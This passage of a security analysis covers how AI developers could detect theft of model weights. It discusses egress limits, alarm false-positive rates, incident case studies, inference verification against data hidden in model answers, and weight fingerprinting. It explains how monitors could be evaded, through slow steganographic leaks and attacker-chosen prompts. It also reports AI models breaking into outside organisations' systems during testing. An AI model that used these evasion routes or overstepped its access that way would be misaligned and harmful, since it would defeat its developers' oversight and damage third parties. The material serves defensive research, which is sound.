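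Smaller models are easier to steal. A model with 100 billion weights at one byte each could be sent out in about nine days at 1 Mbit/s, or in just over two days with fourfold compression. Companies also tend to use their smaller models for most of their traffic, so these models need a higher limit on outbound data. Greenblatt acknowledged that his proposal would work less well for them. If developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each weight, for example through additional training after the main run, size will protect the best models less.

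The developer itself needs to move weights quickly. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies have to reach several companies' data centres. Sending a terabyte to each at 1 Mbit/s would delay every release by three months, so there must be faster routes. A thief would obviously look for these, but they are easier to watch than ordinary traffic because a large transfer should match a planned release and go to a known destination. Staff can investigate any that doesn't. Greenblatt suggested avoiding the need for such routes by carrying the weights from the training site to the serving site on physical storage. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls in general, though it didn't say how many affected the egress limits.

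A thief who carries out a storage device avoids the network, so a limit on outbound bandwidth doesn't slow the theft and the bandwidth monitor doesn't record it. Greenblatt proposed data centres with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance in groups whose members watch one another. He counted it as a big win if an egress limit forced thieves to use physical methods. As far as detection goes, he has a good case, because a physical theft usually requires somebody to enter a guarded building, where cameras and door records may catch them, while a hacker can work from another country.

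Employees with approved access are harder to deal with, because some of them need to handle the weights in bulk. Dean assumed that at the end of 2024, around 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with the weights in their daily research. Anthropic's approval rule also requires employees to give a reason for needing access, and the permission expires automatically. This leaves a record that investigators can compare with what the employee copied. The record is less useful if the colleague who approved the request is an accomplice or approves requests out of habit. A developer can reduce the danger by ensuring that nobody with access to the weights can also raise the egress limit or approve an exception to it.

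## Alarms inside an AI developer, and how they have performed

An egress limit gives staff time to stop a theft only if something prompts them to look. AI developers can collect several kinds of signal, but very few of the resulting alerts will concern a theft. In most publicly known incidents, the developer learned what had happened from an outsider or from a later search of its own records.

### Signals a developer can collect

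Network equipment can record how much data leaves, when, and where it goes. An alarm on outbound traffic compares the amount with what is normal, or looks for unusual destinations. How soon it goes off depends on how much the theft differs from normal traffic. Suppose that a developer's servers send out 600 gigabytes a day, roughly the amount of text OpenAI's models produced daily in early 2024, and that the daily total has a standard deviation of 30 gigabytes. Staff set the alarm at 90 gigabytes above normal to keep false alarms rare. Sending out a one-terabyte file over 30 days adds about 33 gigabytes a day, which has only about a 3% chance of triggering the alarm on any given day.

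Adding up several days works much better, because the stolen data accumulates steadily while the random ups and downs partly cancel out. After *n* days the theft has added 33*n* gigabytes, but the standard deviation of the total is only 30√*n*. The excess reaches three standard deviations on about the eighth day, when the thieves have taken roughly a quarter of the file. Real traffic is less regular than this. If a company's business grows by 5% during the month, that growth adds an average of 15 gigabytes a day, nearly half as much as the theft. Product launches, backups and deliveries of new models to cloud companies also cause false alarms.

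Records of who read the weight files can give an earlier warning, since a thief usually has to read the weights before sending them anywhere. A storage system can record the account, the machine, the file, the time and the amount of data read. An alarm can go off within minutes if an account reads weights it has never used before, or if a complete model goes to a machine that isn't meant to run it. But customer-facing servers also read the whole model whenever they start, and a company with thousands of servers restarts some of them every day. Researchers also read the weights for experiments, often through automated jobs under a shared account, in which case the record doesn't identify the person responsible.

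Anthropic requires colleagues to approve access to its most sensitive weights, which produces a list of approvals. A program can compare this list with the storage records and raise an alert if someone read the weights without approval. A colleague who questions a request can raise an alert earlier, before anyone has touched the files. False alarms can occur when, for example, a permission expires during a long job or an engineer skips the procedure during an outage. A company should have few enough of these to check each one.

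A canary is a decoy file or credential that no legitimate user has reason to touch. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to make one from a model file. A security engineer adds a few instructions to the file and leaves it in a private store under a tempting name. If anyone loads the model, it works as usual but also looks up a unique internet address, which alerts the engineer. The alert may come months after the engineer created the file. NVIDIA expects few false alarms from a well-placed canary, because authorised staff are unlikely to open it.

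NVIDIA's alert comes when someone loads the model, which may be long after they copied it. It also needs an internet connection, so the absence of an alert isn't evidence that no state has the file. The method requires a file format that can contain executable code, and NVIDIA prefers safer formats because attackers can use the same feature to hide malicious code in a model. An alarm in the storage system that goes off when anyone opens the decoy would give earlier warning and work with any format. Backup programs and virus scanners, which open files automatically, would cause most of its false alarms.

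Login systems record which account signed in, from which device and from where. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets, describes an alarm that combines these records with door badge records. If an employee's account connects from one place while their badge opens a door in another, Google's system generates an "Impossible Location Signal" and notifies the security team. The alert can arrive the same day, but business travel and private networks that make a user appear to be elsewhere can also set it off.

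The badge alarm is less useful when employees scan badges for one another. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office in California on three days when he was in China. She testified that employees often did this for one another after Google told them to return to the office, according to The Wire China, which covered his trial. A mismatch between badge and login could therefore just mean that someone was working from home. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch in Ding's case.

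Staff reports can reveal what no system records, such as an approach by a foreign recruiter. They can arrive before a theft, years after it or never, and people report only what strikes them as odd. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge told the court that Ding hadn't said he was in China to raise money for a company. False alarms come from grudges, misunderstandings and prejudice, and they can do more harm than a mistaken network traffic alert. The Wire China notes that most prosecutions of US academics of Chinese origin during the first Trump administration failed. A company that treats Chinese-born staff as suspects may also lose their help, even though they may be the ones Chinese recruiters approach.

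### Why most alerts are false

According to testimony at Ding's trial, Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm wrongly flags one innocent transfer in 100,000. That makes 60 false alerts a day, or 21,900 a year. Suppose also that one theft takes place each year and that the alarm has a 90% chance of catching it. The probability that any given alert concerns a theft is then

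0.9 / (0.9 + 21,900) ≈ 0.004%

or about one in 24,000. This is an accurate alarm by most standards. Nearly all its alerts are false because innocent transfers outnumber thefts by about two billion to one.

False alerts delay the recognition of a theft by taking up the time of the people who check them. If the security team can check 40 alerts a day and receives 60, it falls behind by 20 a day. After three months it has 1,800 unchecked alerts, and if it takes them in order, a new one will wait 45 days. The team can avoid this by making the alarm less sensitive or spending less time on each alert, but either choice makes it more likely to miss a theft. Colleagues also have less reason to look again at an alert that someone has hastily checked and closed. AI models could do much of the initial checking and shorten the queue, but the odds that any given alert is a real theft would stay the same.

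A developer can set a much narrower alarm on weight files. Suppose the alarm covers only complete copies of the weights, staff and servers make 200 of these a day for legitimate reasons, and it wrongly flags one in 1,000. That produces 73 false alerts a year. With one theft a year and the same 90% chance of catching it, about one alert in 82 is real. If thefts happen only once every ten years, about one alert in 800 is real, but the team still gets only about 73 alerts a year and can spend days on each. The alarm misses any copying that doesn't fit its definition, so a developer can't rely on it alone.

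Combining signals also reduces the number of false alerts. Suppose an unusual login accompanies 1% of innocent transfers and half of all thefts, and these rates are the same whether or not the transfer itself looks suspicious. If staff respond only when both alarms go off, Google's 60 false alerts a day in the example fall to fewer than one, but the chance of catching a theft also falls, from 90% to 45%. It would be better to use the login alarm to decide which transfers to check first, and keep the others in the queue.

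### How long recognition took in five incidents

The incidents below are the best public evidence of how well alarms work at AI companies, though none was a confirmed state theft of weights. Some of the dates are approximate.

| Incident | Start | First alert | Recognition | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's removal of Google files | 21 May 2022 | Early December 2023 | 29 December 2023 | Google noticed late uploads; an outside tip exposed the rest |
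| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Later in April | Later in April | An outsider |
| Hacktron's entry into OpenAI | July 2026 | Hacktron's own report | After Hacktron's report | The intruders, who were security researchers |
| Anthropic's test runs | April 2026 | None reported before the review | Late July 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of old records |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI |

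### Google and Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the indictment. The files contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Google's network recorded the uploads, but apparently nothing prompted anyone to examine them. A member of Google's security team testified that the files lacked identifying details that the company's upload monitor relied on.

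On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second account (66, according to The Wire China), and this time Google noticed. Some contained information about other employees, so the security team suspected that he was planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no plans to leave and wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted them, and the investigator closed the case.

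The investigator later testified that Ding had not seemed to be in the office during the call. Google's door records showed that his badge was used to enter the building that day. Each fact had an innocent explanation, but comparing them could have given the investigator a reason to keep investigating.

Three weeks later, on the night of 28 December, Google heard from an outsider that Ding had presented his own start-up at an investor event in Beijing. It suspended his access about an hour later, searched his earlier activity and found the year of uploads. The indictment dates this to about 29 December. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next day. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

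The detection lag was 241 days and the government lag 248, both counted from the last of the main uploads. The first alert came between 21 and 27 days before Google recognized the theft, so the misjudged investigation accounts for about a tenth of the detection lag. A full search on 8 December would have shortened the lag by three weeks, but the files would still have been gone for seven months. Most of the lag arose because a year of uploads had not led to any investigation.

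Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". That seems too harsh for the interview alone. When nearly all alerts are false, an investigator who accepts a plausible explanation and a signed statement will nearly always be right. But Google already had records of the earlier uploads, and found them quickly once it searched. Checking an employee's past transfers before closing a case like this would take little effort compared with what it might reveal.

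Google found the uploads with the help of logs it had kept for a long time. A company that kept its logs for 360 days would have found only the uploads made since January 2023, and one that kept them for 90 days would have found none of the main series. Investigators might still have recovered the files from Ding's personal account, but if a foreign intelligence agency had taken them, a developer couldn't count on getting access to the agency's storage.

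In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

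The courts have therefore not established that Ding stole for a state, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone. He also publicly advertised his Google experience to investors, which gave an outsider something to report. A government would avoid that kind of publicity. On the other hand, Ding's 14,000 pages were probably no more than a few gigabytes, so they were much harder to spot in outbound traffic than a full set of weights would be.

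### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of companies in April 2026, but other people also gained access, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* dates their first use to the day Anthropic announced the model. The Next Web reports that the route had been open for several weeks, but this may refer to the wider flaw that also exposed other models. Anthropic found out through an outside tip within the month.

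The group had asked Mythos Preview only for simple things such as websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Those requests would have looked much like ordinary customers' requests. Copying the weights would have involved far more data, so the case is a poor test of traffic alarms. It better illustrates how hard it is to monitor other companies' systems. Anthropic reported no sign of a breach beyond a vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. If a partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer needs that partner's access records as well as its own.

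Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, broke into OpenAI's systems on 25 July, according to their own account. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes that account and CBS News. The researchers took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach OpenAI's internal code. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they proposed a change to the code from an employee's account. They then reported the flaws to OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), and the story became public in September.

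*Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the whole break-in took less than 72 hours. The published accounts mention no alert at OpenAI before Hacktron came forward, but that is weak evidence that its alarms failed. OpenAI might have noticed something without announcing it, and the researchers didn't stay to find out how long they could go undetected. They reached code, which many employees use every day, but nothing indicates that they reached any weights. The case is better evidence of how quickly skilled outsiders with a commercial AI model can break in. They needed less than three days, while the median espionage victim in Mandiant's data took 122 days to discover an intruder.

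In a different kind of incident, Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during testing. The company discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). The earliest incidents dated to April and Anthropic announced them on 30 July, so it took about three to four months to recognise them. Two of the organisations told Anthropic that they hadn't noticed, and the company was still trying to reach the third. Fortune (2026) and Government Technology's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* report that none of the three had noticed, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic not having reached one of them.

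Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had disclosed its Hugging Face incident on 21 July, so Anthropic needed at most nine days to find evidence it had held since April. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a low base rate, about one in 47,000. If a search wrongly flagged one innocent run in 1,000, reviewers would have to check 141 false alerts, which is manageable for a single review. Developers could repeat such searches every week or month, and each could look for kinds of activity that nobody had anticipated when designing the original alarms.

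A victim of state theft would have a harder task than Anthropic did, because it would have only the traces an intruder left behind, whereas Anthropic had records of its own models' actions. The three organisations were in the victim's position, but Anthropic described the techniques used against them as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, so their failure to notice is little evidence of how well a leading developer's monitoring would work. In a similar case, Google's Gemini model entered three outside systems during a security test. Google learned of this from Irregular, the company running the test, and disclosed it in September.

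Alerts went off at OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July, before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

### Whether an alert usually comes well before recognition

In two of the five cases, a developer's own alarm went off weeks before staff understood what was happening. The gap was 21 to 27 days at Google and 23 days at OpenAI. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's alerts came before the intrusion, so a different response might have prevented it. Most of the files had left Google months before its alarm, so a quicker investigation could only have limited the consequences.

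The other three cases don't appear to fit the pattern, since no published account describes an earlier alarm at Anthropic or OpenAI that staff ignored or misread. Better handling of alerts would have helped in some cases, but developers also need to detect activity that currently raises no alert.

Specific information led to much faster recognition than an ambiguous alert did. Google suspended Ding about an hour after hearing about his start-up, and Anthropic closed the route to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of a tip. Both companies could act quickly because the informant had already picked out one suspicious case from a vast number of innocent ones, which is the hardest part. A canary can help in a similar way, since an alert from a decoy model identifies the file and where someone found it.

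Five cases are too few to establish how often alarms work, especially as all five came to light. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, argued in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that most state attacks are never detected. His evidence was that most targets in leaked US intelligence records don't appear among publicly disclosed attacks. This shows only that the attacks weren't made public, because some victims may have discovered them and said nothing. Still, these five cases were likely easier to detect than the average state operation. Hacktron reported itself, Ding sought publicity, and the AI models acted in tests whose records their developers could search.

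A developer should therefore expect less outside help with a state theft than Google had with Ding. Investigators who receive an unexplained alert about the weights would do better to search the full history of the person or machine involved before closing the case, even if an explanation they are later given sounds reasonable. They have time to do this if the alarm covers only the weights and goes off 73 times a year, but not if it goes off 60 times a day.

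## Checking a model's answers for hidden data

A developer can block or limit most of the traffic leaving the servers that run its model, but it has to let the answers out. An intruder who controls one of these servers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's choice of words. The answers would still read normally and be no longer than usual, so they would not set off an alarm that monitors the amount of outbound traffic.

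Developers can look for data hidden in a model's answers with inference verification, re-running a sample of the answers on a trusted machine to check that the serving machine answered as it should. In tests on fairly small models, a method published in October 2026 usually caught the faster leaks within 14 answers. It missed several slower leaks, which would take months to smuggle out a terabyte unless the intruder controlled an enormous number of machines.

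### Replaying an answer

At each step of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In a common design, the serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The chosen token is the *i* with the largest value of

*l*(*i*) / *T* + *g*(*i*)

where *l*(*i*) is the model's score for token *i*, *g*(*i*) is the random number, and *T* is a setting called the temperature, which controls how much the random numbers matter.

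The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so if the system fixes the seed before the server answers, only one token is correct at each step.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turned this into a procedure:

1. A secure log records each prompt and answer, the seed, and the exact versions of the model and software.
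2. An isolated verification server picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed prescribes at every position.
4. It records a mismatch wherever the answer contains a different token.
5. The security team investigates if the mismatches go beyond what is normal.

The verification server reads the original answer in a single pass and predicts each token from the words that actually came before it. If the server wrote a new answer instead, one different word early on would change everything after it. A chip can also typically read three to ten times as many tokens per second as it can write.

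The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. The sample sizes needed stay the same however many answers the developer sends out.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round the results of their additions, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order in which a server adds numbers depends on its chips, its software and how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. For example, if one token's total is 7.412 and another's is 7.410, a change of 0.003 in either can put the second token ahead.

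Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched between the serving machine and the verifier. Where the tokens differed, usually only two or three were plausible. Commercial services may be less consistent than laboratory machines. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the text, only one next token ever appeared, compared with 99.8% for a Llama model on their own machine.

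A verifier must tolerate some mismatches to avoid constant false alarms. An intruder can hide a little data within that tolerance, and the size of the tolerance determines how fast the weights can leak.

### A limit on the leak

Rinberg and colleagues assumed that the intruder fully controls the serving machine and has an accomplice outside who sends it prompts and reads the answers. The developer still has to control the verification server, the log, the source of the seeds and the random choice of answers to check. Every outgoing answer must also match an incoming request, and the intruder must have no other way of sending data, such as varying the timing of replies.

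These conditions are hard to meet because someone who has broken into the serving machines may also be able to reach the verification server. But the verification server is easier to protect. It can be slow, a separate team can run it, and the developer can cut its outbound bandwidth to almost nothing because it only needs to send out its verdicts.

The researchers counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position, rather than trying to guess how an attacker would encode the data. A position where it accepts only one token can't carry any hidden data, and a position where it accepts two can carry at most one bit. An attacker free to choose any token from the vocabulary of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, could hide about 17 bits in each token. Verification cut this to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or roughly 0.09 bits per token, while wrongly flagging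 about 0.01% of honest tokens.

That slows a leak by a factor of more than 200. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out a terabyte of answers a day, leaking the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A real leak would probably be even slower, because the calculation assumes the attacker uses all the capacity for hidden data that the verifier leaves.

The factor of 200 came from ordinary conversations. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the factor falls to between 60 and 118 if the attacker also chooses the prompts. Stealing the weights would then take two to four months instead of more than 200 days. Kezins recommends adjusting the verifier's tolerance to how predictable the text is at each point, instead of setting it once on ordinary traffic.

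An honest answer of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of containing a flagged token, even at an error rate of 0.01% per token. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to combine flagged tokens into an alarm.

### Adding up evidence across answers

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) proposed a way to do this. In the paper's tests, between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one mismatch, so checking only whether an answer contains one is of little use. The size of the gap between the two leading tokens is more informative, because rounding rarely causes a mismatch when the gap is wide. Harmless mismatches occurred at 10–40% of positions where the gap was narrowest, but at fewer than 0.1% where it was widest.

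The monitor therefore uses seven gap thresholds, starting from zero. An *event* occurs at a threshold if the answer contains a mismatch with a gap at least that wide. The researchers used 125 harmless answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to measure how often each event occurs when nothing is wrong. Because a small sample can understate the true rate, they used a cautious upper estimate of it, *q*.

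For each threshold, the evidence starts at 1. After every answer, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The factor λ controls how much a single answer can change the evidence. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers. It is zero unless events have been more common than *q*, it grows with the excess, and it can't go above 0.5/*q*. The alarm goes off when the average of the seven evidence values reaches 200.

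In a simplified monitor with one threshold, *q* = 0.05 and λ at its cap of 10, an event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.5, and an answer without an event multiplies it by 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

| Answer | Event? | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 10.5 | 110 |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 55 |
| 4 | Yes | 10.5 | 579 (alarm) |

In practice, λ reaches the cap only if events occur in more than about half of all answers. If they occur in 20%, λ settles at about 3.2. Each answer with an event then multiplies the evidence by 4, and each answer without one multiplies it by 0.84, so the evidence typically reaches 200 after about 38 answers.

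### Why false alarms stay rare

If the server is honest and events occur in 5% of answers, the average multiplier in the example is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence rises and falls but does not grow on average.

If 1,000 honest servers each start with evidence of 1, and we freeze a server's evidence once it reaches 200, the total across all the servers never exceeds 1,000 on average. So on average, at most five servers ever reach 200. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 0.5%, even if the monitor runs for years. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that one of their estimates of *q* is too low, which brings the limit to 1%.

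Most tests don't have this property. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 97% chance of at least one within a year.

The 1% limit applies to each monitor separately. A developer that ran 1,000 monitors, one for each group of servers, should expect up to ten false alarms over the monitors' lifetime. A security team could investigate each alarm thoroughly and would know which group of servers to check. A single monitor for the whole company would raise fewer false alarms, but a few compromised servers might go unnoticed among thousands of uncompromised ones.

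### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. One doesn't know the seed and can't tell which token the verifier expects. The other knows the seed and can make deliberate mismatches look more like harmless ones. For each setting, they put together 1,000 runs of 250 answers. The table gives the median number of answers before the alarm for an attacker without the seed. For an attacker with the seed, it gives the share of runs that set off the alarm, at three leak rates in bits per token.

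| Model | Without the seed | With the seed, slowest | With the seed, middle | With the seed, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 answers | 0% at 0.0069 | 46% at 0.0182 | 100% at 0.0357 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 answers | 6% at 0.0103 | 100% at 0.0258 | 100% at 0.0474 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 answers | 0% at 0.0096 | 0% at 0.0238 | 2% at 0.0464 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 answers | 0% at 0.0068 | 0% at 0.0165 | 0% at 0.0304 |

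In every run, the monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed, and it never raised an alarm on harmless answers. At the usual answer length, fewer than about 100 bytes would have leaked by the time of the median alarm. If a developer replayed only one answer in 10,000, the leak would grow to about a megabyte, which is still only a millionth of a one-terabyte file.

The researchers drew all 1,000 clean runs for each model from the same 250 harmless answers, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent runs would provide. The mathematical argument is a better reason to expect few false alarms, provided that its assumptions hold.

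The same team also tried a much simpler rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classes as dangerous. It missed every leak by the attacker without the seed and raised false alarms in nearly every harmless run. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed this rule, and it was bound to do badly on harmless traffic because a run of 250 answers contains at least 50,000 tokens. Even an error rate of 0.01% would produce about five false flags per run.

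Knowing the seed helps the attacker a great deal, so keeping it secret is one of a developer's most useful defenses. One way to do this is to have a separate, trusted machine pick the tokens. Developers shouldn't assume that the seed would stay secret if an intruder had complete control of a server, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume this either.

The monitor did worst on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These two produced three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the other two models, including more across wide gaps, so deliberate mismatches stood out less. A tiny rounding difference may change which weights a mixture-of-experts model uses, which would change its scores much more than the rounding alone would. Four models are too few to establish that this is the cause.

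A monitor might still catch the leaks missed here, because a busy service sends out 250 answers in a moment and a developer could calibrate the monitor on far more than 125. Suppose six of the 125 calibration answers (4.8%) triggered an event. The cautious estimate *q* would then be about 14%, and a leak that raised the true rate to 10% would not trigger the alarm, however long the monitor ran. If calibrating on 12,500 answers gave the same 4.8%, *q* would be about 5.5%, and a monitor with one threshold would typically catch the leak after about 330 answers. A leak that hardly changes the rate of events would still be difficult to catch.

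### How long an undetected leak would take

The fastest leak that the monitor missed in every run carried 0.0304 bits per token. Leaking a one-terabyte file (8 × 10^12 bits) at 0.03 bits per token would take about 2.7 × 10^14 tokens. If the compromised machines produced a trillion tokens a day, several times OpenAI's whole output in early 2024, the leak would take 267 days. On OLMoE-1B-7B, the monitor caught a leak of 0.0464 bits per token in only 2% of runs, and at that rate the same file would take 172 days to leak.

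Both times assume that the thief doesn't compress the file. Fourfold compression would cut 267 days to 67.

The number of tokens matters just as much. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, all under the attacker's control. At 0.1 bits per token, a rate based on the results of Rinberg and colleagues, the attacker could send out hidden data at 40 Mbit/s, and a terabyte would take less than three days. At 0.03 bits per token, it would take about eight days.

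Cankaya and colleagues call this a worst case, and few intruders would control every chip in a data centre. If a data centre produced a trillion tokens a day, an intruder who controlled 1% of its machines would need 73 years to leak the weights at 0.03 bits per token. Verification makes a leak through the answers impractical for an intruder with a few servers, but the developer can't rely on it alone against someone who has taken over the software that every server runs. A capable state would most want to control that software, so the developer needs to check it separately.

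### Small secrets and a changing service

Inference verification, like an egress limit, can't prevent the theft of small research secrets. At 0.03 bits of hidden data per token, sending three kilobytes would take 800,000 tokens. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out that many in less than a tenth of a second.

The limit on false alarms also depends on the service staying the same. If customers start asking for different things, or the developer installs new chips or software, harmless mismatches may become more common and set off the alarm. The developer then has to recalibrate the monitor, which could become a regular task because AI companies change their services often.

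Calibration has to use answers from a server known to be uncompromised. If an intruder is already leaking data when the developer collects the answers, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. The risk is serious because state intruders can go unnoticed for more than a year. Producing the calibration answers on a clean, isolated machine would reduce the risk, but that machine would need to have the same hardware and software as the real service.

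Removing the harmless mismatches would solve several of these problems. If honest machines always agreed exactly, one mismatch would be enough to justify an investigation, and the attacker would have almost nowhere to hide data. Until recently, removing them made a service much slower. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made answers independent of the other requests on the server while adding 4–17% to the time per token, compared with 67% to more than 900% for existing methods. *BlockLock* (2026) reports a delay of under 1% for protecting a single chosen request, in tests with four requests at a time.

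Both results are from November 2026. To match the serving machine's output exactly, a verifier must still reproduce the conditions on that machine. Cankaya and colleagues suggest logging which requests the server handled together and which software versions it used, then replaying the requests on identical hardware or on software that imitates it. A company that serves one model on several kinds of chip would need a verifier for each kind.

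### Larger models and actual use

The leak-detection tests used models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Leading models are probably far larger, and nobody has published how often they produce harmless mismatches on a busy commercial service. If their mismatches resemble those of the two mixture-of-experts models, the poorer test results are a more accurate indication of how well detection would work on leading models.

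Commercial services also use shortcuts that the tests left out. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which leaves more room for hidden data.

However, the attackers' accomplice in the October tests received the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens along with each answer, which might not happen in practice. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding them would defeat the leaks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, though a slower kind might still work.

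Replaying answers should take only modest computing power if a developer checks a small sample. Keeping the records may be harder, because the log has to cover every prompt and answer, including those customers would rather have deleted. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting each customer's suspicious tokens under a pseudonym that changes regularly, so that staff look at the customer's conversations only when the count is high.

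Verification also finds ordinary faults, which gives developers another reason to use it. Karvonen and colleagues mention an error in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks and made some answers worse. Their method could detect a cheaper, less precise version of a model within 300 tokens. But many alerts will be about faults like these, so responders will still have to work out whether an alert concerns a leak.

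Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It has also begun signing all tokens that pass between its internal systems, which makes tampering in transit easier to detect. The signing has already exposed one harmless fault. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote three of the main papers on the subject, so the company knows the method.

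But checking which weights produced an answer doesn't show whether the server chose each word as it should. Karvonen and colleagues describe one technique with this limitation, which compares a model's internal calculations and can detect altered weights from just two tokens. Anthropic hasn't said whether its prototype replays answers with a fixed seed, how much traffic it covers or whether it checks for hidden data. No other leading developer appears to have announced a comparable system.

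## Recognising a stolen model after it has left

A developer that misses the copying may still recognise its model when someone else publishes it or sells access to it. Researchers have built tests for both situations. Tests that compare weights are almost always right, and tests that use only a model's answers are usually right. Neither helps if a state runs the stolen model on its own machines and gives outsiders no access.

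### Comparing the weights

These tests look for a fingerprint, a feature of a model's weights or answers that identifies a copy. A thief may well fine-tune a stolen model, which means training it further on new material. Fine-tuning can change every number in the file, so the developer can't rely on checking whether two files are identical.

Before training starts, a developer fills a new model with random numbers. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of them, and models that started from different random numbers don't share those traces. One trace is the order of the hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. A model would give the same answers with its units in any other order, so the order comes from the random start. If unit 1 in a suspect model resembles unit 1 in the developer's model, unit 2 resembles unit 2, and so on through thousands of units, coincidence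 is not a plausible explanation.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, based a statistical test on this. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how well the pairs preserve the order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between two paired units. In a layer with four units, if each unit pairs with the one in the same position, every *d* is zero and ρ is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and ρ is 0. The test converts ρ into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two models had started from separate random weights.

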